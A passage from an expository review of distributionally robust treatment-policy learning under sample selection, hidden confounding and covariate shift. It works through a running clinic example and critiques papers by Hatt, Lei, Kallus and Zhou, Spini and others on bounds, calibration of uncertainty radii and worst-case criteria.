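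The fraction of scores in the tail depends only on $\Gamma$, and the selection rate $s$ affects only how much weight the tail gets. In the five-point example, the worst fifth is the single score of 0.1, so the result is $0.625\times0.5+0.375\times0.1=0.35$. This is the value in the table row with a mean weight of 1.

At the clinic, the direct method gives each patient the expected recovery rate of their group. For the policy of treating everyone, the worst fifth of the scores belongs to group B, and the worst-case value is $0.625\times0.60+0.375\times0.20=0.45$, which is the true value in the town. Treating no one is worth 0.50, so a learner choosing between the two correctly treats no one. If the scores were the individual 0/1 rewards, the worst-case values would be 0.375 for treating everyone and 0.3125 for treating no one, and the learner would treat everyone. As with the joint KL ball,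 a worst case over individual 0/1 rewards does not change the ordinary ranking.

### Learning by convex approximations

Hatt and colleagues use logistic policies, which treat a patient with probability $\sigma(\theta^\top X)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Because this curve is S-shaped, an algorithm that optimises the worst-case value by changing $\theta$ in small steps may stop at a poor solution.

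Their remedy starts by writing the curve as a difference of two convex functions, $\sigma=g-h$. For negative $z$, $g(z)=\sigma(z)$ and $h(z)=0$. For positive $z$, $g$ continues as the straight line $\tfrac12+\tfrac z4$, and $h$ is the gap between that line and the curve. Each record's score and the policy's worst-case cost are then also differences of convex functions.

The learning procedure repeats the following steps:

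1. At the current $\theta$, replace the subtracted convex function by its tangent.
2. Minimise the resulting function, which is convex, so any local minimum is a global one.
3. Use the solution as the next $\theta$, and stop when it hardly changes.

A tangent lies below a convex function, so subtracting the tangent instead of the function gives an upper bound on the true worst-case cost that is exact at the current $\theta$. Lowering this bound therefore never makes the policy's worst case worse, but like the earlier learners, the procedure can stop at a local optimum. Hatt and colleagues ran it from random starting points.

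The proof mistakenly considers only $n+1$ possible sets of weights. That would be right if the scores had the same order under every policy, but the order changes with $\theta$. The decomposition still works in samples of reasonable size, because the convex function that the proof adds is large compared with the weight of any single record. Even with $u/l=25$, about 160 records are enough.

### The generalisation bound

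Suppose the true density ratios lie between $l$ and $u$ and rewards lie between $-C$ and $C$. Hatt and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, every policy in the class satisfies

$$V_{\text{target}}(\pi)\ \ge\ \hat V_\Gamma(\pi)-2C\,\frac ul\,K_\psi\left(\mathcal R_n(\Pi)+\sqrt{\frac{18\log(4/\varepsilon)}{n}}\right).$$

The Rademacher complexity $\mathcal R_n(\Pi)$ measures how well policies in the class can match random signs. It shrinks at the rate $n^{-1/2}$ for logistic policies. The constant $K_\psi$ is 1 for direct scores and $(1+\eta)/\eta$ for doubly robust ones, where $\eta$ is the smallest propensity.

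For the town, with $u/l=4$ and 95% confidence, the last term alone is about $71/\sqrt n$ for direct scores, so it falls below 1 at about 5,000 records. For doubly robust scores with $\eta=0.2$, the term falls below 1 at about 180,000 records.

According to the abstract, the learned policies can't do worse on the target population than on the training data. The theorem guarantees only that, apart from sampling error, they do at least as well on the target population as the worst-case value the analyst calculated from the training data. Treating everyone does worse in the town than at the clinic, which contradicts the abstract's claim but is consistent with the theorem. The theorem also doesn't bound regret, so it doesn't show how close the learned policy is to the best one.

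### When selection depends on the treatment or the outcome

The density ratio allows selection to depend on anything in the record, including the treatment and its outcome. But computing the scores also requires propensities or outcome models, which the analyst estimates from the selected records. The proof uses the true functions instead, on the grounds that estimating them hardly affects the rate. This is justified only if the true functions can be recovered from the selected records.

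Suppose all patients belong to group A and a coin toss decides who gets the treatment. Treated patients recover with probability 0.7. The clinic has complete records for 80% of its patients, but for only 40% of the treated patients who didn't recover, because many of them went elsewhere. This selection process is within the limits for any $\Gamma$ above 4.3.

In the records, 82% of treated patients recovered and 46% of patients received the treatment. Unconfoundedness also fails there. Among the untreated patients on record, 70% would have recovered under treatment, not 82%, as long as their own selection was unrelated to how they would have responded. Even if someone told the analyst the true density ratios, most of the estimates for treating everyone would be wrong:

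| Score, weighted by the true density ratios | Estimated value (truth: 0.70) |
|---|---|
| Direct | 0.82 |
| Inverse propensity, propensities from the records | 0.76 |
| Doubly robust, both models from the records | 0.69 |
| Inverse propensity, known coin-toss probability | 0.70 |

The direct score has the most serious problem. It depends only on the context, which is the same for every patient here, so reweighting the patients can't change the average score. The worst-case value is therefore 0.82 at every $\Gamma$, even for a population where the actual recovery rate is 0.70.

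Selection before treatment is less harmful. If patients join a trial and a coin toss then assigns the treatment, their prospects may influence who joins, but treatment is still random among those who do. The propensities are therefore unchanged, and unconfoundedness still holds. However, the direct score still does not account for selection on outcomes. If patients who would recover under treatment were twice as likely to join as other patients in the same context, the trial would again show a recovery rate of 82%.

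Inverse propensity scores reflect individual outcomes, but they make the worst-case value needlessly pessimistic. For example, suppose a treatment always works and a coin toss assigns it to half of the patients. For the policy of treating everyone, treated patients have a score of 2 and untreated patients 0. With $s=0.5$ and $\Gamma=4$, the worst-case weights emphasise the untreated patients, and the closed form gives a value of 0.40. The true value is 1 under any selection process, because everyone recovers under treatment.

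The theory therefore supports the method best when selection depends only on the context, or when a trial recruits people before assigning treatment and the analyst uses inverse propensity or doubly robust scores.

### The simulation

Hatt and colleagues simulated patients with five context variables and a hidden yes/no trait. The variables and the trait both influenced the effect of treatment, which was assigned by coin toss. A patient entered the training data with a probability of about 0.975 if treatment helped them and 0.025 if it harmed them. Under their formulas, treatment helps about 15% of the target population but 87% of the patients in the training data.

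Hatt and colleagues compared ordinary logistic policies with robust ones for each of the three scores, at values of $\Gamma$ up to 10. The robust policies had lower regret in the target population at every $\Gamma$ above 1. The largest reduction, up to 40%, came at $\Gamma=8$, which they describe as the true value.

The selection probabilities match that value on one side only. The overall selection rate is about 0.167, which gives the following ratios and limits:

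| Patients | True density ratio | Limit at $\Gamma=8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Harmed by treatment | 6.7 | At most 6.8 |
| Helped by treatment | 0.17 | At least 0.27 |

The upper limit holds, but the lower one fails for the 87% of training patients whom treatment helps. $\Gamma$ would have to be about 195 for the odds bound to hold on both sides. The algorithm uses only the ratio $u/l$, so $\Gamma\approx11$ would be enough for it. Even so, the target population lies outside the uncertainty set at $\Gamma=8$, and the generalisation bound therefore doesn't apply to the best result.

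The simulation also favors any method that makes a policy more cautious. Compared with the best rule based on the context, treating no one has a regret of only about 0.11 in the units of the outcome, while treating everyone has a regret of about 3.6. A learner that treated fewer people would improve on the ordinary one even if it didn't find the right people to treat. A baseline that treats no one would have shown how much the robust learner adds.

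### The HIV trial

The test on real data used the same HIV trial as Mo and colleagues but compared zidovudine plus zalcitabine with zidovudine alone in 1,056 patients. As $\Gamma$ increased, the robust policies assigned the combination to fewer patients. Hatt and colleagues consider this reasonable because women are underrepresented in the trial and benefit less from the treatment.

Nobody knows the true value of these policies in the wider population, so the test can't show whether treating fewer patients was an improvement. The explanation also has problems. Hatt and colleagues state that 5.8% of the trial's patients were women, but the share is 17% in the dataset that Mo and colleagues describe. The trial team's own comparison of the sexes, *Differences between women and men in adverse events and CD4+ responses* (2000), included 438 women and 2,029 men, so 18% were women.

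The treatment effects are doubtful too. Hatt and colleagues report average effects of −8.97 for men and −1.39 for women, where negative numbers mean a benefit. Mo and colleagues report the same numbers for a comparison with a different drug, didanosine, where negative numbers mean harm. The two reports are unlikely to both be right. Even if Hatt and colleagues' figures were correct, the average woman would still benefit from the combination, so a larger share of women would not by itself be a reason to treat fewer people.

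Selection into HIV trials can also be too strong for any odds bound, because women whom the eligibility rules exclude have no chance of entering the data. Mo and colleagues cite a finding that the rules of many trials by the same research group would have excluded 28–68% of the HIV-positive women in a cohort considered representative.

A more recent test with a different method gives little further support. *Candidate-Set Sensitivity of Proximal Pessimistic Policy Selection* (2026) imposed selection on data from the International Stroke Trial, leaving fewer than 5,000 of the 19,433 usable patients in each sample. The learner was given only a noisy proxy for whether a patient was 75 or older. The estimated difference in 14-day outcomes was about 0.0003, with a margin of error of 0.0014, so the test found no measurable improvement.

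### Limiting only the selection that contexts can't explain

Hatt and colleagues use one limit for all selection, although some of it is easy to measure. Sahoo and colleagues describe an online survey about vaccination in which people without a college education were underrepresented by at least 20 percentage points. Researchers can correct for education by comparing the survey with the census, but not for trust in health authorities, which probably also influenced who answered.

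Sahoo and colleagues therefore let selection depend on the context in any way and limit only what remains:

$$\frac1\Gamma\le\frac{P(S=1\mid x,y)}{P(S=1\mid x)}\le\Gamma.$$

This limit applies to probabilities, not odds, separately in each context. A smaller $\Gamma$ is usually enough because it doesn't have to cover differences in education.

They also show that a single overall limit can protect the wrong predictions. In their example, a model predicts outcomes for two groups, the larger of which makes up three quarters of the data. The outcome is 4 or −4 in the small group and 10 or −10 in the large one, and two thirds of outcomes are positive in each. The ordinary predictions are 1.33 and 3.33. If positive outcomes may be overrepresented, a cautious analyst would move both predictions towards zero. At $\Gamma=1.5$, a limit within each group moves both to zero. The single limit leaves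 the small group's prediction at 1.33 and moves the large group's to 1.00, which reverses their order. The worst case concentrates on the large group because its errors are larger, and the small group gets no protection at any $\Gamma$.

Their learning method needs no separate search for the worst distribution. For a loss $\ell$, it minimises the average of

$$\frac{\ell}{\Gamma}+\Big(1-\frac1\Gamma\Big)a(X)+\Big(\Gamma-\frac1\Gamma\Big)\big(\ell-a(X)\big)_+$$

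over both the prediction rule and an extra function $a(x)$, which learns where the worst tail of losses begins in each context. The result is the CVaR form again, with $l=1/\Gamma$ and a separate tail for every context.

### Policies under the conditional limit

Lei, Sahoo and Wager (2023), in *Policy Learning under Biased Sample Selection*, apply this model to randomised trials. Selection may depend on the context and both potential outcomes but not on the treatment, so the randomisation survives. In each context, the lowest mean reward for an action is

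$$q(x,a)=\frac{\mu(x,a)}\Gamma+\Big(1-\frac1\Gamma\Big)\mathrm{CVaR}_{1/(\Gamma+1)}\big(Y(a)\mid x\big),$$

where $\mu$ is the mean reward in the trial. The same formula with the upper tail gives the highest mean. At $\Gamma=1.5$, the clinic's recovery rates have these ranges:

| Group | With treatment | Without treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 to 0.80 | 0.33 to 0.67 |
| B | 0.13 to 0.30 | 0.33 to 0.67 |

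The clinic's choice depends on the guarantee it wants. If it wants the best worst-case value, it compares the lower ends of the ranges and treats only group A. If it currently treats no one and wants to be sure of an improvement, it continues to treat no one, because group A's recovery rate could be 0.55 with treatment and 0.67 without. If it currently treats everyone, it stops treating group B, because that group's highest possible recovery rate with treatment is below its lowest possible rate without.

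A third option is minimax regret, which minimizes the largest possible gap between the chosen policy and the best policy for the true population. Blanchet and colleagues rejected a similar definition of regret because the gap doesn't vanish with more data. That objection doesn't matter here because Lei and colleagues use regret to choose a policy, not to measure estimation error. The best deterministic rule picks the action whose range has the higher midpoint. At the clinic, this again means treating only group A.

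The comparison with the current policy must allow for the worst combination of the two ranges. In group A, the lowest rate with treatment and the highest rate without it can occur together if the patients who don't recover with treatment would have recovered without it. A trial never shows both outcomes for one patient, so it can't rule this out. Lei and colleagues prove that the worst combination is always possible for continuous outcomes.

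Lei and colleagues tested their learner on a simulation with one context variable $x$ between −3 and 3. Treatment raises the outcome by 1.5, but if a person has a hidden trait and $x$ is positive, it also lowers the outcome by $5x$. In the trial, 20% of people have the trait, so the ordinary rule is to treat whenever $x<1.5$. If $\Gamma=2$, the trait could be twice as common in the target population. Ignoring the small random noise, the rule with the best worst case then treats only if $x<0.75$. A clinic that already treats everyone and wants a guaranteed improvement would make no change, because the trait could also be half as common. Over six repetitions, the policies learned for the best worst-case value and for guaranteed improvement performed about as well as the exact rules. Lei and colleagues left an algorithm for minimax regret to later work because the optimisation problem is not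 convex.

The conditional limit suits a learner that can choose freely in every context, because the mix of contexts doesn't affect which policy is best for it. When the policy class is restricted and there is no data on the target contexts, the model of Hatt and colleagues has an advantage, because its single limit also covers changes in the mix.

### Hidden confounding instead of hidden selection

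Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, use almost the same mathematics for a different problem. Their training data come from the target population, but something unrecorded influenced who got which treatment. Their example is hormone replacement therapy. In the observational part of the Women's Health Initiative, women who took hormones had 40–50% less coronary heart disease. In the parallel trial, the hormone group had more heart disease, and the researchers stopped that arm early.

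Their model limits the odds of treatment, with $\Gamma$ now measuring how far the true propensity can be from the recorded one. If the recorded propensity is $\pi_0(a\mid x)$, the correct inverse weight lies between

$$1+\frac1\Gamma\Big(\frac1{\pi_0(a\mid x)}-1\Big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad1+\Gamma\Big(\frac1{\pi_0(a\mid x)}-1\Big).$$

A treated patient in group B has a recorded propensity of 0.2 and an ordinary weight of 5. At $\Gamma=2$, the correct weight could be anywhere from 3 to 9. Replacing $\pi_0(a\mid x)$ with the selection rate $s$ in the formulas for these bounds and multiplying by $s$ gives the limits $l$ and $u$. An analyst can estimate $\pi_0(a\mid x)$ from the records, which contain no information about $s$.

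Kallus and Zhou also divide by the total weight separately for each treatment. This avoids the needless pessimism about a treatment that always works, because the weights of untreated patients can no longer affect its estimated value. They maximise the worst-case improvement over a baseline policy, such as the current standard of care. If the policy class includes the baseline and $\Gamma$ is large enough, the learned policy does no worse than the baseline, apart from an error of order $n^{-1/2}$. In a semi-synthetic test based on the Women's Health Initiative data, ordinary learning from the confounded records did harm, while the robust policies could improve on the baseline.

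In *A Convex Framework for Confounding Robust Inference* (2023), Ishikawa, He and Kanamori trace this odds bound to Tan's 2006 work and credit Kallus and Zhou with extending it to policy learning. According to *Kernel Conditional Moment Constraints for Confounding Robust Inference* (2023), the linear programs behind the earlier methods give lower bounds that are too conservative, and Dorn and Guo derived the exact bound in 2022 from quantiles of the reward in each context.

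Hospital records can have both problems, since some patients never come to the hospital and doctors choose treatments for reasons they don't write down. The two values of $\Gamma$ are then separate assumptions, and each covers only one of the problems. Research on the combination is at an early stage. *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* considers the simpler case where outcomes are missing but everyone's context is recorded. Even there, it allows for a hidden influence on selection but leaves hidden influences on both selection and treatment to an extended version.

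## Choosing how much shift to guard against

Every method so far takes the size of the uncertainty set as given. The training data can't determine this size, because the clinic's 1,000 records are equally likely whether it later opens a branch with a different mix of patients or never changes. More records would describe the original environment more precisely, but not the next one. Cross-validation on randomly held-out records doesn't help either, because those records also come from the training environment, so it tends to select whichever size works best without a shift.

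The data can supply a radius only for sampling error. In *The s-value*, Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021) note that small reweightings of a sample yield confidence intervals, a technique called empirical likelihood. For a mean of 1,000 observed outcomes, a 95% interval corresponds to a KL radius of about 0.002. The branch is outside that radius, at a distance of 0.223, and more records would shrink the radius without changing the distance.

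### What a wrong choice costs

If the radius is too small, the new environment may lie outside the set, where the guarantee doesn't hold. If it is too large, the learner gives up value to protect against environments that never occur.

Suppose the clinic must treat everyone or no one, and the analyst guards against a change in the mix of patients. At any context radius above 0.105, the robust choice is to treat no one. This lowers the recovery rate from 60% to 50% if no shift comes, and raises it from 45% to 50% at the branch if the branch opens. With a 10-point loss against a 5-point gain, the protection raises average recovery only if the branch has a probability above two thirds, which the worst-case criterion does not take into account.

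Blanchet and colleagues call the choice of radius "more a managerial decision rather than a scientific procedure". One of their suggestions is to treat robustness as insurance: the decision-maker sets a maximum gap between the best ordinary value and the best worst-case value, then picks the largest radius that stays within it. This needs no data on past shifts, but the radius then reflects the gap the decision-maker will accept, not which shifts are likely. If the clinic can choose any policy and the maximum gap is 5 points, the joint ball's radius can be at most 0.0055, which is far too small to include the branch.

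The rule also overstates how much value the clinic gives up by guarding against shift. At that radius the robust policy still treats only group A, so the clinic loses nothing if the environment stays the same. The value given up is the loss in the original environment, which never exceeds the drop in worst-case value and can be much smaller.

### Distances between past sites and periods

For the Michigan voting data, Blanchet and colleagues estimated the radius from differences between cities. They drew 20% of the cities at random and estimated the KL divergence of the voters in those cities from the voters in the other cities. The estimate, based on logistic regressions, adds the divergence in voter characteristics to the average divergence in turnout given those characteristics. In 100 repetitions, about 90% of the estimates were below 0.2.

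This procedure may understate the shift when a policy moves to a single city. KL divergence is convex, so a pooled group of cities diverges from the rest by at most the average of its members' divergences. But sampling noise inflates the estimate. With 64 kinds of people, the usual large-sample formula gives an average estimated divergence of about 0.3 for a sample of 100 from an unchanged population, and 0.03 for a sample of 1,000.

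Comparing sites also misses any change that affects all of them. Every Michigan record comes from the same election, so differences between cities can't show how voters would respond to the same letters in another year.

Analysts can choose how much shift to guard against by comparing outcomes from different periods. Adjaho and Christensen show that the radius of their transport ball is the largest possible change in the average treatment effect, and also in the average untreated outcome, so an analyst can calibrate it from untreated outcomes alone. In an experiment on business training in Kenya, untreated firms had average profits of 1,467 shillings after one year and 1,493 after three, a drift of 13 shillings a year. For a policy that starts four years after the experiment, they suggest a radius of about 50. The training raised profits by 157 shillings after one year, so with a radius of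 50 the worst-case gain is 107.

This calibration misses changes that affect only treated people. If the clinic's illness becomes resistant to the drug, untreated patients recover as often as before, so the calibration suggests a radius of zero.

### A small sample from the new environment

Mo and colleagues choose the radius using a calibration sample from the target population. They learn one rule for each of several radii, estimate each rule's value on the sample and keep the rule with the highest estimate. The sample can be a small randomised trial, or it can contain only contexts, in which case they estimate the values using treatment effects estimated from the training data. In their simulations, a sample of 50 cases was enough for a reasonably good choice.

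At the clinic, the two kinds of sample miss different shifts. The table gives the approximate chance that a sample of 50 target patients leads the analyst to the better choice between treating everyone and treating no one. It assumes that the analyst knows the original recovery rates and that the trial treats half of its patients.

| What has changed | Trial with outcomes | Contexts only |
|---|---|---|
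| Half the patients are in group B | 64% | 90% |
| The illness resists the drug | 84% | Almost 0% |

When only the mix of contexts changes, contexts are more informative than outcomes, because outcomes in a trial of 50 are noisy. But contexts can't be used to detect the resistant illness.

In this example every radius leads to one of two policies, so calibrating the radius with the target data amounts to choosing between those policies. The data may have better uses. *Discussion of Kallus (2020) and Mo, Qi, and Liu (2020)* (2020) considers other strategies and conjectures that the robust rule may be too conservative under large covariate shifts, because only a large uncertainty set would work well for such a target. If the branch has registered its patients, the analyst can instead reweight the old records to match them.

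### One covariate known in the target population

Hatt and colleagues' method requires a bound $\Gamma$ on selection odds and the share $s=P(S=1)$ of the target population that entered the data. An analyst who knows the target population's age distribution can estimate the probability of selection at each age, average it to get $s$, and take the largest odds ratio at any age as $\Gamma$.

This procedure misses selection on anything unrelated to age. If groups A and B have the same age distribution in the clinic's town, it gives $\Gamma=1$, although the true value is 4. Even when selection depends on age, the selection probability at a given age is an average over people with more extreme probabilities. For a given $s$, the procedure can therefore make $\Gamma$ too small but not too large, apart from sampling error.

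The two age distributions also don't determine $s$. Comparing them gives only the ratio $P(S=1\mid\text{age})/s$, so the analyst also needs to know the size of the target population. If the known covariate in the town is the patient's group, $s=0.1$ with $\Gamma\approx2.7$ and $s=0.5$ with $\Gamma=4$ fit the comparison equally well. Either pair gives the correct worst-case value of 0.45 for treating everyone. Combining $\Gamma=2.7$ with $s=0.5$ gives 0.52, and the clinic would wrongly treat everyone.

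For practitioners without such data, Hatt and colleagues suggest setting $s$ to about 1/2 if the study is randomised. This confuses treatment assignment with participation. Randomisation determines which participants get the treatment, whereas $s$ is the share of the target population that participates in the study. Their HIV trial enrolled about 2,000 people from a population of hundreds of thousands, so $s$ was below 1%.

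At $s=1/2$, the largest allowed density ratio is $\Gamma$ times the smallest, but this factor approaches $\Gamma^2$ as $s$ approaches zero. With $\Gamma=4$, the limits on the density ratio widen from 0.625 and 2.5 to about 0.25 and 4, and the worst-case value of treating everyone at the clinic falls from 0.45 to 0.30. Using $s=1/2$ for a small trial therefore makes the uncertainty set much too small.

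### Held-out countries

For the International Stroke Trial, Luong and colleagues measured the transport distance from the pooled training patients to the patients of each large training country. They used the 90th percentile of these distances as a reference for the context radius. They had no reference for the outcome radius, so they tried four values. They held out groups of countries in turn, combined these four values with context radii between zero and twice the reference, and kept the combination with the best average score in the held-out countries.

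The validation scores differed by little, so they are a weak basis for choosing a radius. The score was 45.74% without robustness and 46.62% for the winner, but halving the winner's outcome radius lowered its score to 45.20%. The joint-ball learner scored 46.58% in validation at every radius but finished 7.5 points behind the winner in the test countries.

Averaging over held-out countries also favors the radius that does best on average, whereas a worst-case method is meant to guard against the least favorable shift. The procedure doesn't account for changes since the trial that affect every country, such as better routine care for stroke patients.

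### The smallest shift that changes the decision

All of these procedures choose a radius first and then find a policy. An analyst can also work backwards and report how large a shift would have to be to reverse a conclusion. Let $Z$ be a quantity with a positive mean, such as a treatment effect, and let $\delta^*$ be the smallest KL divergence at which its mean reaches zero. The dual formula gives this number directly. The worst-case mean stays at or above zero as long as $-\log E_{P_0}[e^{-Z/\alpha}]\ge\delta$ for some $\alpha$, so

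$$\delta^*=\max_{\alpha>0}\Big\{-\log E_{P_0}\big[e^{-Z/\alpha}\big]\Big\}.$$

Gupta and Rothenhäusler report $e^{-\delta^*}$, which they call the stability value. It lies between 0 and 1, and a value near 1 means a tiny shift is enough. They suggest treating values above 0.6 ($\delta^*$ below 0.51) as a warning, but add that the threshold should depend on the shifts one expects. For a normally distributed quantity, the stability value is 0.61 when the mean is one standard deviation above zero.

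Stability differs from statistical significance. The four small datasets in Anscombe's quartet have nearly identical regression slopes and p-values, but the stability values of the slopes range from 0 to 0.63.

If only the contexts can shift, $Z$ is the mean effect in each context. At the clinic, $\delta^*$ is then 0.105, the radius at which the robust choice switches, and the stability value is 0.90. If outcomes can change too, $Z$ is the individual effect, and $\delta^*$ falls to 0.010, assuming that a patient's two potential outcomes are independent within each group. The claim that treating everyone beats treating no one is fragile either way, but when outcomes can change, a radius about a tenth as large is enough to overturn it.

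*A Simple Measure of Robustness for External Validity under Covariate Shifts* (Spini, 2021) develops the context version, with a debiased estimator that allows flexible models of the treatment effect. Its main example is the Oregon Health Insurance Experiment, a 2008 lottery that offered public insurance to uninsured people on low incomes. The contexts are the 64 combinations of six yes/no characteristics, including sex, smoking and being over 50.

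| Outcome | Effect of winning the lottery | $\delta^*$ | Standard error of $\delta^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient visits | 0.062 | 0.424 | 0.152 |
| Out-of-pocket expenses | −0.058 | 0.327 | 0.102 |
| Cholesterol test | 0.036 | 0.158 | 0.073 |
| Prescriptions | 0.026 | 0.054 | 0.046 |
| Emergency-room visits | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.018 |

To interpret these figures, Spini used census data to measure how much the people in each state who would roughly have qualified differ from the participants. The census covers all the characteristics except smoking. For out-of-pocket expenses, 24 states differ by less than 0.327, so the benefit would persist there if neither smoking nor responses differed. If smoking added as much divergence as the other five characteristics together, only three states would stay below 0.327.

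Sampling error matters just as much. Spini recommends focusing on the lower confidence limit, because overestimating $\delta^*$ exaggerates robustness. For out-of-pocket expenses, the one-sided 95% lower limit is about 0.16, and only Oregon, Washington and Colorado fall within that distance. The effect won't necessarily reverse in a state beyond the limit, because $\delta^*$ describes a shift in the most damaging direction.

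That direction can be hard to spot. In the closest population with no reduction in out-of-pocket expenses, the share of smokers falls from 64% to 54%, and none of the other five shares moves by more than six points. Changing the share of smokers alone would produce a divergence of only 0.02. Most of the shift is in how the characteristics combine, so comparing averages one at a time would miss it.

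Spini also converts distances into the sample sizes needed to detect them. The lottery participants differ from Oregon's census population by a divergence of 0.13, which takes 116 people to detect with 80% power. By the same reasoning, about 40 registered patients would usually be enough to detect a change in the clinic's patient mix large enough to reverse its decision.

Adjaho and Christensen propose a similar stress test for policies, plotting a policy's worst-case value against the radius. In one of their invented populations, many people with large effects are near the boundary between treatment and no treatment. Once the radius exceeds 0.36, the best linear rule is to treat everyone. For comparison, the average treatment effect in that population is 0.25. Unlike Spini's measure, this test also covers changes in outcomes.

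### Value, gain or regret

The analyst also has to decide what to protect. Suppose the clinic treats another illness that has a severe and a mild strain, and nobody knows which will arrive. Half of treated patients recover, whichever strain they have. Without treatment, 30% recover from the severe strain and 70% from the mild one.

| Policy | Severe strain | Mild strain | Worst value | Worst gain over treating no one | Largest regret |
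|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.50** | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| Treat no one | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 | **0.00** | 0.20 |
| Toss a coin for each patient | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.10 | **0.10** |

Each criterion selects a different policy. The worst-case value suits a clinic that must guarantee a minimum recovery rate, but it can depend entirely on an environment in which every policy does badly. If a third strain fixed the recovery rate at 0.10 under every policy, the three policies would tie on worst-case value, although their worst gains and largest regrets would stay the same.

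The worst-case gain suits a decision-maker who must not make things worse than they would be without treatment. Adjaho and Christensen show how much this criterion favors treating no one. When outcomes are unbounded and can move by a transport distance of at most $\delta$, the worst case lowers every policy's value by $\delta$. It also lowers every policy's gain by $\delta$, except that of treating no one, which is always zero. Worst-case gain and worst-case value therefore agree on every comparison between policies that treat someone. This remains true when contexts can move too, provided that a single transport ball limits both contexts and outcomes.

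The same result holds at $\delta=0.15$ because the clinic's recovery rates are far enough from their limits. The clinic should treat everyone if it compares worst-case values, but no one if it compares worst-case gains. The worst-case values are 0.45 for treating everyone and 0.35 for treating no one, and the corresponding gains are −0.05 and zero.

Regret measures how much better the clinic could have done with a different policy, so it is less sensitive to environments where outcomes are bad under every policy. But it depends on which alternatives are available. Without the coin toss, treating everyone and treating no one would tie. Regret is also harder to optimise.

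*Minimax Regret Estimation for Generalizing Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Multisite Data* (2024) applies minimax regret to estimating treatment effects with data from several sites. In simulations where the mix of contexts shifted, the minimax-regret estimator performed best in the worst case, while an estimator that pooled the sites was more sensitive to differences between the sites and the target. The simulations measured error in the estimated treatment effects, so they don't show which criterion leads to better policies.

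### How large real shifts are

The calibration exercises double as measurements of real shifts, although on different scales.

| Comparison | What differs | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan cities, a random 20% and the rest | Contexts and outcomes | KL below 0.2 in about 90% of splits |
| US states and the Oregon participants | Five characteristics | KL from 0.13 to 1.61, median 0.36 |
| Stroke patients in four test countries and in training | Age and consciousness | 3% to 19% of patients in a different context |
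| Untreated Kenyan firms, one and three years on | Average profits | 13 shillings a year |

The distances between states are larger than most radii in the experiments on robust learning, typically 0.1 to 0.4. These distances reflect only five characteristics and leave out any difference in responses. Sampling noise may have inflated some of the largest, which are for small states such as Vermont and Wyoming. But even Oregon's own eligible population is at a distance of 0.13, more than twice the shift that could cancel the effect on prescriptions.

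Responses probably differ as well. In *Beyond Reweighting*, observed covariates explained little of the variation between replications, so a ball around the context distribution alone leaves out much of what changes between real studies.

### Are worst cases too pessimistic?

A joint ball large enough to cover the measured shifts has a worst case that is nearly useless as a forecast. At a radius of 0.36, the median distance between the states and the Oregon experiment, treating everyone at the clinic has a worst-case value of 0.19, compared with an ordinary value of 0.60. With a context ball of the same radius, the worst-case value is 0.41. Real shifts aren't chosen to minimize the value, so the actual value would usually be higher than the worst case, but we can't tell from either ball how much higher.

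Blanchet and colleagues reply that a low worst-case value does not measure how much value is lost by using a robust policy. In the voting data, robust policies had nearly the same ordinary value as non-robust ones. The exact radius also mattered little in one of their simulations. Policies learned at a radius of 0.2 had higher worst-case values than non-robust policies at every radius tested, from 0.02 (0.216 against 0.214) to 0.4 (0.065 against 0.060).

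This is a reasonable defence of robust learning, where worst-case values only have to rank policies, but a weaker one of robust evaluation, where the worst-case value is itself the answer. Even for learning, a method that gives up little reward can also provide little protection. With 0/1 rewards, the joint ball leaves the policy unchanged, so it neither lowers reward at the clinic nor raises it at the branch.

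Restricting the kind of shift is a better way to reduce pessimism than shrinking the radius. Adjaho and Christensen prefer a general set, but accept that a researcher with good reason to assume a specific mechanism can get sharper results. If the clinic knows only the mix of patients will change, it can use a context ball. At the right radius, the worst case in this ball matches the branch exactly, but the ball gives no protection if the clinic is wrong and the illness becomes resistant.
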